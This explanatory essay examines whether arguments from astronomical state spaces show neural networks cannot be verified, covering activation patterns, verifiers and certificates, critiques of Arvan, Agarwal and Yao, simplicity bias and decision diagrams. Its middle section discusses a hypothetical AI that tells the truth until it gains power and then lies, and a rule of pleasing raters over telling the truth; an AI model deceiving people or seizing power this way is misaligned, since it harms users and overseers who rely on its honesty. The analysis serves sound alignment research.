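# Are neural networks too large to verify? What arguments from astronomical state spaces do and do not show

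## What the large numbers count, and what it means to verify a network

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tried. It descends from program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a short factorial routine correct. The field has had most of its success with small networks. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) notes that a wide gap remains between the networks current methods can handle and those real applications need.

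Some writers hold that nobody can close this gap. A network's state space, the set of all configurations it can be in, has more members than the universe has atoms. Any search or test covers a vanishingly small share of that space, so they conclude that nobody can verify or understand the system. The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a version of this argument from size, with a comparison to chess, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. Each later section tests one step of the argument or one way around it.

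People who quote an astronomical number of "configurations" may be counting the network's inputs, its internal on/off patterns, the values its weights could have had, or the functions it might compute. These counts differ enormously in size and support different conclusions.

### Networks and tokens

A neural network is a function built from layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum z through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU is active when it passes z on and inactive when it gives 0. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the network is in use.

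Swisa and Katz work through a toy network with two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, 2x1), the other computes max(0, x1 − x2), and the output y is the second value minus the first. At x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.7, 2x1 is 0.6 and x1 − x2 is −0.4, so the first ReLU is active, the second is inactive, and y = −0.6. An activation pattern is a record of which ReLUs are active. Every input that shares this pattern gives y = −2x1. If both ReLUs are active, y = −x1 − x2, and if neither is, y = 0. Within one activation pattern, a ReLU network of any size computes a single linear function.

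A more useful example is VerticalCAS, an open-source controller loosely based on a collision-avoidance system for airliners. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaces a 1.22 GB table of scores with nine trained networks that take up 103 KB, one for each advisory the pilot might have received a second earlier. Each network takes three numbers: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's vertical speed, and the seconds left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Five layers of 25 ReLUs turn these into nine scores, one per advisory ("do not climb", "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and so on), and the controller issues the advisory with the best score.

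A language model is a network that reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and accepts up to 131,072 tokens at once. Its 117 billion weights are stored in a 60.8 GiB file.

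### Four different counts

The number of inputs is the easiest to work out. With 50,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 50,000^1000 prompts, or about 10^4699. The number grows quickly with prompt length. DeepSeek (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens, so the number of full-length prompts is finite but has more than five million digits.

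Activation patterns are internal to the network. Each of N ReLUs is either active or inactive, so there are at most 2^N patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The limit for each network is therefore 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

But 2^N is only an upper bound, and even the toy network above never reaches one of its four patterns. Its second ReLU can't be active while the first is inactive, because x1 would have to be at most zero and also greater than x2, which is never negative. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) estimates that networks with random weights have about N^n / n! patterns on average when the ReLUs greatly outnumber the n inputs. In the paper's experiments, training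 changed the number little. For a VerticalCAS network, with 125 ReLUs and three inputs, the formula gives roughly 326,000 patterns, compared with an upper bound of 4 × 10^37. The reduction depends on having few inputs, and when inputs outnumber neurons, the paper's bound is 2^N again.

The number of possible weight settings is a count of possible networks. A file of B bits can hold 2^B different contents, so a network stored in B bits is one of at most 2^B networks that could be stored in that space. Someone verifying a particular network already has its weights and can ignore the other settings. The comparison with atoms also means little, since any 34-byte file has more possible contents than the universe has atoms.

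The largest count is the number of possible functions. There are 2^m strings of m bits, and a function from m bits to one bit assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are 2^(2^m) such functions. That is 256 for m = 3 and 2^1024, or about 10^308, for m = 10. Once m is large, no single network architecture comes close to representing all of them, because files of B bits can encode at most 2^B different functions.

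The table applies the four counts to one of the nine VerticalCAS networks and to gpt-oss-120b.

| What varies | Formula | One VerticalCAS network | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | options per position, to the power of the number of positions | 2^96, about 8 × 10^28 (three 32-bit numbers) | about 10^695,000 (prompts of full length) |
| Activation patterns | at most 2^N | 2^125, about 4 × 10^37 | does not apply |
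| Weight settings | 2^B | about 10^28,263 (2,934 weights and biases of 32 bits) | about 10^(157 billion) |
| Yes/no functions of the input | 2^(number of inputs) | 2^(2^96) | 2^(10^695,000) |

The last column has no entry for gpt-oss-120b because the model uses a different nonlinear step, SwiGLU, which does not have two distinct states. The model does make another kind of discrete choice. In each of its 36 layers, it routes every token to 4 of 128 sub-networks, or "experts", which allows about 10^253 routes for a single token.

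By any of these measures, the small aircraft controller is also far too big to search exhaustively. Trying all 2^96 inputs at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years. Julian and Kochenderfer nonetheless proved it safe, under stated limits on how the two aircraft move. So a large count alone doesn't determine whether a network can be verified.

### Properties, verifiers and certificates

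A property, or specification, precisely states what a system must or must never do on a given set of inputs. Albarghouthi writes properties in two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For example, a collision-avoidance controller must never output "climb" when another aircraft is directly above. For VerticalCAS, one could write this rule as a requirement that none of the three climb advisories gets the best score on any input where the other aircraft is 100 to 1,000 feet higher and the time to loss of horizontal separation is zero. The property doesn't restrict how the network computes its scores.

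An input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition is a counterexample. *Reluplex* and most later work treat verification as a search that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Violations occur in controllers of this type. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows a vertical collision-avoidance network that issues an advisory to climb, then switches to an advisory to descend in a situation where that is unsafe.

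How feasible verification is, and how much it guarantees, depend greatly on which inputs the property covers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks for the same kind of controller on every point of a grid of encounters and stored the correct answer for each error in a lookup table that overrides the network. The combined system is right at every grid point but has no such guarantee between the points, whereas earlier work that they cite certified whole continuous regions. Checking every grid point is feasible because the grid is small (the original VerticalCAS table has 36.4 million states), but it establishes a weaker property.

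A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a property and reports whether the property holds. It is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the property, and complete if it certifies every system that satisfies it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that always answers "no" is sound and one that always answers "yes" is complete. A complete verifier may also need more time than is available. Katz and colleagues' method is complete, but it ran out of time checking whether one of the drone networks never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

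A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong results if its software has bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 contest in which one tool appeared to verify every instance of a benchmark of image networks. The result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. They then trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks fail to find, and found that several leading verifiers certified false properties.

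A certificate guards against this kind of error by giving others evidence they can use to check a verdict without redoing the search. For a violated property, the counterexample is enough, since anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. The field's yearly competition relies on this. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to supply an input, which the organisers run themselves. However, computers round numbers, while many verifiers reason as if arithmetic were exact, so an input very close to the boundary can pass or fail this check depending on the software that runs the network.

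A property that holds has no such short witness, so its certificate is a proof, which records deductions that a separate, simpler program can check line by line. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as increasingly necessary for people to rely on verifiers' results.

An examiner's options also depend on access. With black-box access, the examiner can only choose inputs and see outputs, for example by entering an altitude and reading the advisory. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b has white-box access, but ordinary users of commercial chatbots do not. With black-box access, the number of possible inputs is a serious obstacle because each trial covers only one, but an examiner with white-box access to a VerticalCAS network has a complete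 definition of its behaviour in about 12 KB.

### Proving, estimating and explaining

Disputes about size tend to run together three aims that call for different evidence.

Verifying a network can mean proving a single property of it. This is easier than proving the network correct in every respect, which Albarghouthi calls unrealistic for tasks such as recognising cats, because nobody can write down mathematically what the right answer is. Katz and colleagues proved a narrower statement for 42 of their drone networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The VerticalCAS networks give the same advisory as the original table only 94.9% of the time, so they do not reproduce the table, but there is still a proof that they avoid near-collisions.

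Another aim is to estimate how often the system fails on inputs drawn from some distribution. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) pursues probabilistic guarantees for networks based on the VerticalCAS code, in a setting where a human pilot may respond late or already be accelerating the wrong way. A probability is a natural measure here because chance is part of the problem. But a controller that fails once in a billion encounters still violates the property that it never fails. Its failure rate may also rise sharply if the mix of encounters changes, whereas a proved property holds for any mix of inputs that stays within its precondition.

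A third and probably the most ambitious aim is to explain how the whole network works. This requires an account of the internal computation that a person can follow and use to predict what the network will do in new cases. Proving that a network has a property does not require such an account. Katz and colleagues call the structure of large networks "incomprehensible to humans" and give this as a reason to verify them by machine.

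Arvan makes the same objection to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and to interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. He argues that the evidence in both comes from a tiny subset of the situations a model could meet. That describes red-teaming well, since each test tries one situation. It applies less well to a proof that covers a whole region of inputs, or to an explanation drawn from the weights, which are the same in every situation.

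## Arguments from the number of functions a network could compute

In his January 2025 Scientific American article, Arvan writes that a chessboard has only 64 squares, yet chess allows between 10^111 and 10^123 "total possible moves", more than the number of atoms in the universe. (Numbers of that size are estimates of possible games, not moves.) He argues that ChatGPT, which he says has about 100 billion neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters, is vastly more complex than chess. Because its users can type anything they can think of, he considers the number of functions such a model could learn "for all intents and purposes, infinite". To know that the model is aligned, meaning that it acts in keeping with human values, researchers would need to know how it behaves in every situation it might encounter, but they can test only a few.

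Chess is an odd choice of example, because people know a good deal about every possible game. For instance, a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one. Checking that a diagonal move never changes the colour of the bishop's square is enough to prove this for all 10^123 games.

"Infinite" also overstates the number of functions for any existing model, because its possible prompts and weight file are both finite. Arvan's argument would lose little without the word, though, because its core requires only two functions.

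### Two rules that fit the same record

In Scientific American, Arvan compares two functions a model could be computing. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie in pursuit of its own goals. Everything researchers observe before that moment fits both functions, so Arvan concludes that no research can tell them apart until it is too late. That date has passed, but the same argument can be made with a later one.

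The article summarises a longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*, where Arvan draws on well-known puzzles in philosophy. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined a sceptic who asks how people know that they have always meant addition by "plus". Perhaps they meant "quus", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 can't rule this out from past sums. Any finite body of evidence fits more than one theory, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

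The same problem arises for a thermostat that has turned the heating on below 20 °C every day for ten years. Its record fits the rule "heat below 20 °C", but it also fits "heat below 20 °C until next January 1, then never again", and a similar rule for each later date. The thermostat has one input and two possible outputs, yet Arvan's reasoning gives as much reason to distrust it as to distrust ChatGPT. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the trillions of parameters or the number of atoms in the universe.

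In practice, people look at how a thermostat works to decide whether its behavior will change on some future date. An old mechanical one has a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch, and no part of it keeps track of the date. People also dismiss the possibility of such a change where they can't inspect a mechanism. Past observations of falling objects fit a law of gravity that lapses in 2030, but physicists ignore that law because a simpler one explains the same data.

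Defenders of Arvan's argument accept this appeal to simplicity for nature but reject it for language models. They say that training algorithms can have complicated and unintended effects on how a model behaves when its circumstances change. This concern is reasonable, but it is a claim about what training tends to produce, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. An argument based on this claim no longer depends on how many functions are conceivable.

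In the *AI & Society* paper, Arvan also argues that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because for every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely more misaligned ones fit it too. Counting gives probabilities only when every item is equally likely. The functions on an endless list can't be equally likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1, while equal positive numbers added endlessly exceed 1 and zeros add up to 0. Arvan's claim that misaligned functions outnumber aligned ones is also doubtful. For each future date, there is a function that starts giving deceptive answers on that date, and another that keeps giving truthful answers but switches to British spelling. Both lists are endless, and nothing in the evidence makes one longer than the other.

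Arvan thinks looking inside the model doesn't help, because language models are so complex that researchers have to work out what a model has learned largely by observing its outputs and internal activity. This is a fair criticism of some current methods. Researchers often name an internal feature after the passages that activate it in a sample of text, but the feature may respond to something else in text outside the sample.

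Unlike an emerald, a stored model has weights that already define its output probabilities for every prompt, so an examiner who holds the file doesn't have to guess which of many functions the model computes. A model with fixed weights learns nothing new, so Arvan's warning that a model may learn misaligned concepts later doesn't apply to it. Such a model can react to a date only if the date reaches it through its input. If a system updates its weights or keeps notes between sessions, the definition of its function must include the update rule or the notes. Kripke considered a reply of this kind and objected that a physical machine can break down, so its behaviour doesn't settle which function it stands for. For a deployed model, this leaves the familiar engineering risk of faulty chips and corrupted files.

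A network's weights define the function it computes, but it can be hard to work out what follows from that definition. For example, nobody can tell from the weights of gpt-oss-120b whether the model would lie if it controlled a power grid. This is difficult partly because of the computation required and partly because it is hard to say precisely what counts as a lie or as control. Both problems may be severe, but neither comes from having endless hypotheses and no way to choose among them.

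Arvan's objection also applies to his own remedy. He proposes to keep AI systems in line as societies do with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But a system that responds to deterrence and one that will stop responding to it on January 1, 2031 could have the same record before that date. Anyone who relies on incentives therefore accepts some inference from limited evidence.

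### What training favours

How much an unlimited supply of dated rules matters depends on how much weight each one should get. Suppose every extra bit needed to describe a function halves its weight, and no complete description is also the beginning of another. If the words "until a certain date, then lie" take 10 bits, not counting the date itself, then all the dated versions together weigh at most 1/1,024 as much as the plain rule, because the weights of the dates sum to at most 1, however many dates there are. The 10 bits are illustrative, and experiments would have to show whether training weights functions in anything like this way.

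In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks to learn functions from seven bits to one bit, a setting small enough to measure. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They trained each network on the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better, as long as the function they had to learn was fairly simple.

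Mingard and colleagues set the weights of untrained networks at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. Any given simple function came up far more often than any given complex one, with each additional bit of complexity roughly halving a function's probability. The number of functions doubles with each bit, so the two effects cancelled, and complex functions did not crowd out simple ones despite being far more numerous.

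Starting from weights with a much wider spread weakened this preference. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this no longer offset the greater number of complex ones. These networks made clearly more errors on simple targets than the networks with the narrower spread, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues tested directly whether having more functions available harms learning. They capped the complexity of the functions a learner could return, then raised the cap in steps, each of which allowed exponentially more functions. The random learner's error rose steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the cap had passed the target's complexity.

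The number of functions has a legitimate use in learning theory, where it helps bound a learner's error rate. Under a classical bound, a learner that chooses from a class of H functions and fits m training examples perfectly has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate on new examples of at most (ln H + ln(1/δ))/m. For 2^128 functions, 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.4, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. It doesn't imply that the learner will fail, and Mingard's networks, which had all those functions available, often succeeded.

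The explanation for their success is disputed. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that explanations based on simplicity leave a gap. The classical theorems link good performance on new data to the simplicity of the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual function it ends up with, and no theorem links that to good performance. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption look like a familiar principle. Mingard's group had acknowledged part of this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), noting that a bias towards simple functions helps only if the data are simple in a similar sense, and will probably hurt on more random data.

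The bias also varies with the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds one form of it, a preference for slowly varying functions, in networks with ReLUs but not in those with S-shaped activation functions. The bias also depends on the size of the weights and the number of layers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trains activation functions that suit particular datasets better than ReLUs do, and so identifies tasks on which the bias of ReLU networks is a disadvantage.

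*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports as a recurring finding that common ways of building and training networks very strongly favour simple, compressible functions, so we still cannot assume that all functions are equally likely. But most of the evidence comes from networks far smaller than a commercial language model, so it only weakly supports any particular claim about ChatGPT.

A preference for simple functions also bears on only some of the failures that worry Arvan. It counts against a rule with an arbitrary date in it, but gives no protection against a misaligned rule that is itself simple. "Give answers that the raters approve of" may be no more complicated than "give true answers", and the two rules give different answers wherever the raters are mistaken. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues more generally that when a simple solution appears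 to solve a hard problem, it probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in the training data and will fail elsewhere. And if the training data themselves reward a change of behaviour on a certain date, a network that fits the data will have learned the change.

### Agarwal's threshold classifier

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, where tractable means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Any two of these properties are possible together. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but not tractable, methods that certify only a limited region of inputs are sound and tractable but not complete, and a procedure that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

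Agarwal derives the trilemma partly from known results on computational hardness and undecidability, and partly from a "statistical barrier". The idea is close to Arvan's. A fast verifier can check only finitely many inputs, and no finite set of observations determines how a system behaves on infinitely many.

The paper's example is a system with a single parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. It takes a number x in the same range and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give different answers only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same nine answers from both. It is unsound if it certifies both and incomplete if it rejects both.

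Agarwal then generalises from nine queries to any number. A verifier that tries n values of x divides the range into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which is 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. Systems with thresholds inside this gap give identical answers to every query. If the line between aligned and misaligned systems runs through the middle of the gap, a sound verifier has to reject all the aligned systems in the gap, which cover a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

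The proof assumes that systems giving identical answers must receive identical verdicts, which is valid for a verifier with black-box access. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system as input, and the definition of tractability allows it time polynomial in the size of θ. A verifier that has θ can compare it with 0.05. This comparison is sound, complete and fast, so the paper's example contradicts the theorem as stated.

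Even a black-box examiner who knows the requirement can do better here than the theorem allows. Given the input x = 0.05, every system with θ below 0.05 outputs 1 and all the others output 0. This one query distinguishes θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 and misclassifies only the system with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal's proof of the lower bound rules out such a query by fixing the queries before choosing where the line between aligned and misaligned falls. Most real systems have no single input that settles the question, so black-box verification remains a problem for them.

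There is another reason the theorem can't hold for verifiers that read the weights. Agarwal maintains that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For ReLU networks and the usual kind of property, which sets linear limits on inputs and outputs, a counterexample is quick to check. So if P equalled NP, a fast, sound and complete verifier for these properties would exist. Proving that no such verifier exists would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which no one has yet done. Methods that read the weights also don't have to try inputs one by one. In Agarwal's experiment with a small trained network, one such method certifies a whole continuous region of inputs at once.

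The statistical barrier still applies to people who can only prompt a commercial chatbot. For those who have the weights, the trilemma depends entirely on the hardness and undecidability results, which concern verifiers that must give the right verdict on every system in some class. A developer usually needs to certify only one system, and may be able to design it to be easier to certify. An incomplete verifier can be good enough for this purpose, even if it would fail to certify many other aligned systems.

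Agarwal recommends that anyone who makes a safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs, error rate and specification the remaining guarantee covers, and what it leaves uncovered. This advice doesn't depend on the flawed proof. Agarwal applies it to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure comes from an internal set of test prompts and doesn't guarantee anything about the model's behavior on other prompts. Readers of safety reports would benefit if developers routinely stated this kind of limitation.

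### Yao's rare safe policies

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with a paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules a system should follow, but to teach a system to be safe they would need examples drawn from such a list. Taken literally, this would also rule out teaching a network to read handwriting, whose rules nobody can list either. Yao is concerned with perfect safety, though, and supports the paradox with five "pillars of impossibility". Based on two of the results behind these pillars, Yao claims that safe systems are so rare among all possible systems that nobody could find one.

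Yao counts a system's possible policies, meaning functions from its inputs to its outputs. If exactly one of the 2^(2^m) yes/no policies on m bits is safe, the safe fraction is 2^(−2^m), or about 10^−308 for m = 10. But Yao sometimes uses m for the number of input bits and sometimes for the number of different inputs. This matters a great deal because ten different inputs allow only 2^10, or 1,024, yes/no policies.

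The assumption that a single policy is safe matters more. Yao's example of a safe policy, which outputs 0 for every input, is useless but also about the easiest program to write.

Most safety rules restrict some outputs and leave the others free. If a rule fixes the correct output on r inputs, each fixed output halves the number of permitted policies, so the rule leaves a fraction of 2^(−r), however many bits m the policies read. With r = 20, about one policy in a million obeys the rule. The fraction shrinks at the rate Yao describes only if the rule covers more and more inputs as m grows. Some real rules do, and a rule that fixed half the outputs for m = 10 would leave about one policy in 10^154. So Yao may well be right that safe policies are extremely rare.

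But a function's rarity among all possible functions is little evidence of how hard it is to make. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so there are about 10^(23.8 million) different functions from input orders to output orders. Exactly one of them always sorts the numbers from smallest to largest. First-year students write it in a few lines of code because they work from a description of what they want rather than drawing functions at random.

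Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes a similar mistake in another debate. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues presented a proof that systems like language models can't learn to produce language at a human level. According to Guerzhoy, they had proved only that such systems can't learn some functions, not that human language is one of them. Similarly, what is true of most policies may not be true of the policy that a developer trains or writes.

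Yao's geometric result concerns the space of a network's possible weight settings, which has one dimension per weight. Yao claims that the settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe have "measure zero" in this space, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A network is robustly safe if it produces no catastrophic output on any input or any slightly altered version of one.

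The proof supposes that the safe settings do have some volume. Then there must be a safe setting whose close enough neighbours are nearly all safe too. Yao assigns each setting a safety margin, counts it as safe if the margin is at least some value ε, and argues that a small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. This is right for a setting whose margin is exactly ε, but a setting with a larger margin stays safe under small enough changes, because the margin varies continuously with the weights, as the proof assumes. Yao's argument therefore applies only to the edge of the safe region, which usually has no volume.

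A network with only four parameters refutes the theorem. Its output is y = b + v · max(0, wx + c), where x lies between 0 and 1, and it counts as unsafe if y is ever negative. With b = 10, v = −1, w = 1 and c = 0, y is never less than 9. If all four parameters can change by up to 1 in either direction, then at worst b falls to 9, v falls to −2, and wx + c rises to 3, which still gives y = 3. Every setting within these limits is therefore safe, and these settings fill a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 2 and a volume of 16. The same holds for a larger network with a big enough constant added to its output.

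Yao's own data fit the theorem poorly. In a sample of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 0.01. This threshold is looser than robust safety, so the sample doesn't directly refute the theorem. But Yao presents the figure as support for the claim that safe policies have measure zero, and random draws should almost never land in a set with no volume. Two further theorems depend on safe policies having measure zero. The first is that training will almost never reach a safe policy, and the second is that no finite amount of data can guarantee one.

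Yao estimates that finding the safe region of a network with a million weights by trying starting points would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts. Yao compares this with the number of atoms in the universe, which is less than 2^266, and concludes that the search would need a computer larger than the known universe.

Training instead repeatedly measures which small change in the weights would reduce the error, and makes that change. In the simplest case, the error is the squared distance from one ideal setting of the weights, so its graph is shaped like a bowl. With a suitable step size, each step halves the distance, and less than a millionth of it remains after 20 steps. This holds for two weights or a million. With a million weights, a point drawn at random from the ball centered on the ideal setting, with the starting point on its surface, would have less than a one in 10^6,000,000 chance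 of landing as close. Real error surfaces are much more irregular than a bowl, and training can get stuck or settle on something unwanted. But the number of dimensions alone doesn't prevent training from reaching a small target.

Ordinary training can produce a network that random sampling would almost never find. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. It estimated the chance that weights drawn at random, from the distribution that supplied the model's starting weights, would give almost the same predictions as the trained model. The estimate was about one in 10^(360 million), which the paper compares to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. This is far less likely than Yao's one in 2^1,000,000, which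 is about one in 10^301,030.

The comparison is limited because nobody set out to produce that exact model. A great many others would have predicted text equally well, so the chance of drawing an acceptable model at random must be higher. Scherlis and Belrose also warn that methods of this kind often underestimate the volume.

Rarity becomes a concern when nothing in training or design favours the property. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained only to predict text to satisfy a safety rule that almost no network satisfies. Training can select for the rule only if breaking it increases the error that training reduces. This is difficult to arrange for disasters that are rare or have never happened. Yao makes a stronger point here, that an event with a probability of one in a million will seldom appear in fewer than a million examples. Developers can simulate such events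 or build the restriction into the system, but they then need a way to check that it holds.

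## Symbolic methods that check sets of states without listing them

In the late 1960s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a computer at his university multiplied correctly. According to its documentation, the machine could multiply any two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, and one multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra (1970) pointed out in *Notes on Structured Programming* that the machine would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime. Its users still needed all of them to be right, because nobody could predict which ones would come up.

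Dijkstra used his number to argue that testing is hopeless and proof is necessary, whereas people who make the argument from size use numbers like this to argue that proof is hopeless. Someone who treats the multiplier as a black box can only test a sample of input pairs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the mechanism's structure into account.

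Dijkstra wrote his proofs by hand, but hardware engineers and mathematicians have since built programs that do much of this reasoning automatically. They are called symbolic because they work with descriptions of sets of states instead of listing the members. For example, "the last bit is 0" exactly describes the set of even 64-bit numbers, which has about 9 × 10^18 members.

### Decision diagrams

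A binary decision diagram is a flowchart for a function that takes bits and returns 0 or 1. The simplest version is a tree that tests the first bit, branches on the result, tests the second bit, and so on until it reaches an answer. For 64 bits, the tree has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, endpoints. Bryant's 1986 paper *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* gave two rules for shrinking it. The first merges identical parts of the flowchart into one copy and redirects the arrows to it, and the second deletes any test whose branches both lead to the same place.

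For example, the parity function returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. After ten bits, its decision tree has 1,024 branches, but the answer depends only on the remaining bits and on whether the count so far is even or odd. The 1,024 subtrees are therefore copies of two, and merging the copies leaves two nodes. The same happens at every level after the first, so the finished diagram for 64 bits has one node for the first bit and two for each of the other 63, or 127 decision nodes in total, plus two endpoints for the answers.

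A program builds the diagram without ever building the full tree, by starting with a tiny diagram for each input bit and combining diagrams gate by gate, following the circuit. At worst, each combination takes time roughly proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Bryant also proved that, once the order of the bits is fixed, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so two circuits compute the same function exactly when their diagrams match.

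Suppose two circuits each compute the parity of 64 bits using 63 XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. One circuit arranges the gates in a chain, and the other arranges them in a tree, so that a signal passes through only six of them. A program that builds a decision diagram for each circuit gets the same 127-node diagram for both, which proves that the circuits agree on all 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. If a wiring error changed one circuit's output, the diagrams would differ and the program could read a counterexample from them.

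The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. Consider a function of 32 pairs of bits that returns 1 if both bits in at least one pair are 1. If the diagram tests the two bits of each pair together, it has 66 nodes, counting the endpoints. If it tests the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits, it has 2^33 nodes, or about 8.6 billion. Bryant explains the difference by imagining a machine that reads the bits one at a time. With the first order, the machine has to store only whether it has found a pair of 1s and, when it is midway through a pair, the previous bit. With the second, it has to store all 32 first bits, so the diagram needs a separate branch for each of their 2^32 combinations.

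No order is good for multiplication. Bryant showed in 1986 that under every order, at least one output bit of a multiplier needs a diagram that grows exponentially with the length n of the two numbers. In 1991 he proved that the middle bit needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes under any order. Woelfel raised this lower bound to 2^(n/2)/96 in *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (2000). For two 128-bit numbers, the new bound is about 1.9 × 10^17 nodes, while the parity of the same 256 bits takes 511. Both functions have 2^256 possible inputs, so the number of inputs can't explain the difference. A diagram's size depends on how much information about the bits already read still affects the answer.

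Bryant's theorem is about one way of representing a multiplier, and engineers have found others, including algebra. If bits are the numbers 0 and 1, an AND gate with inputs a and b outputs ab, and an XOR gate outputs a + b − 2ab. A half adder, the circuit that adds two bits, uses the AND gate for the carry and the XOR gate for the sum bit. The carry counts double, so the circuit's total is 2ab + (a + b − 2ab), which simplifies to a + b. This proves the half adder correct for every input without trying any. To verify a multiplier, a program starts from the requirement that the output equals the product of the inputs, replaces each signal with the formula for its gate, and checks that all the terms cancel.

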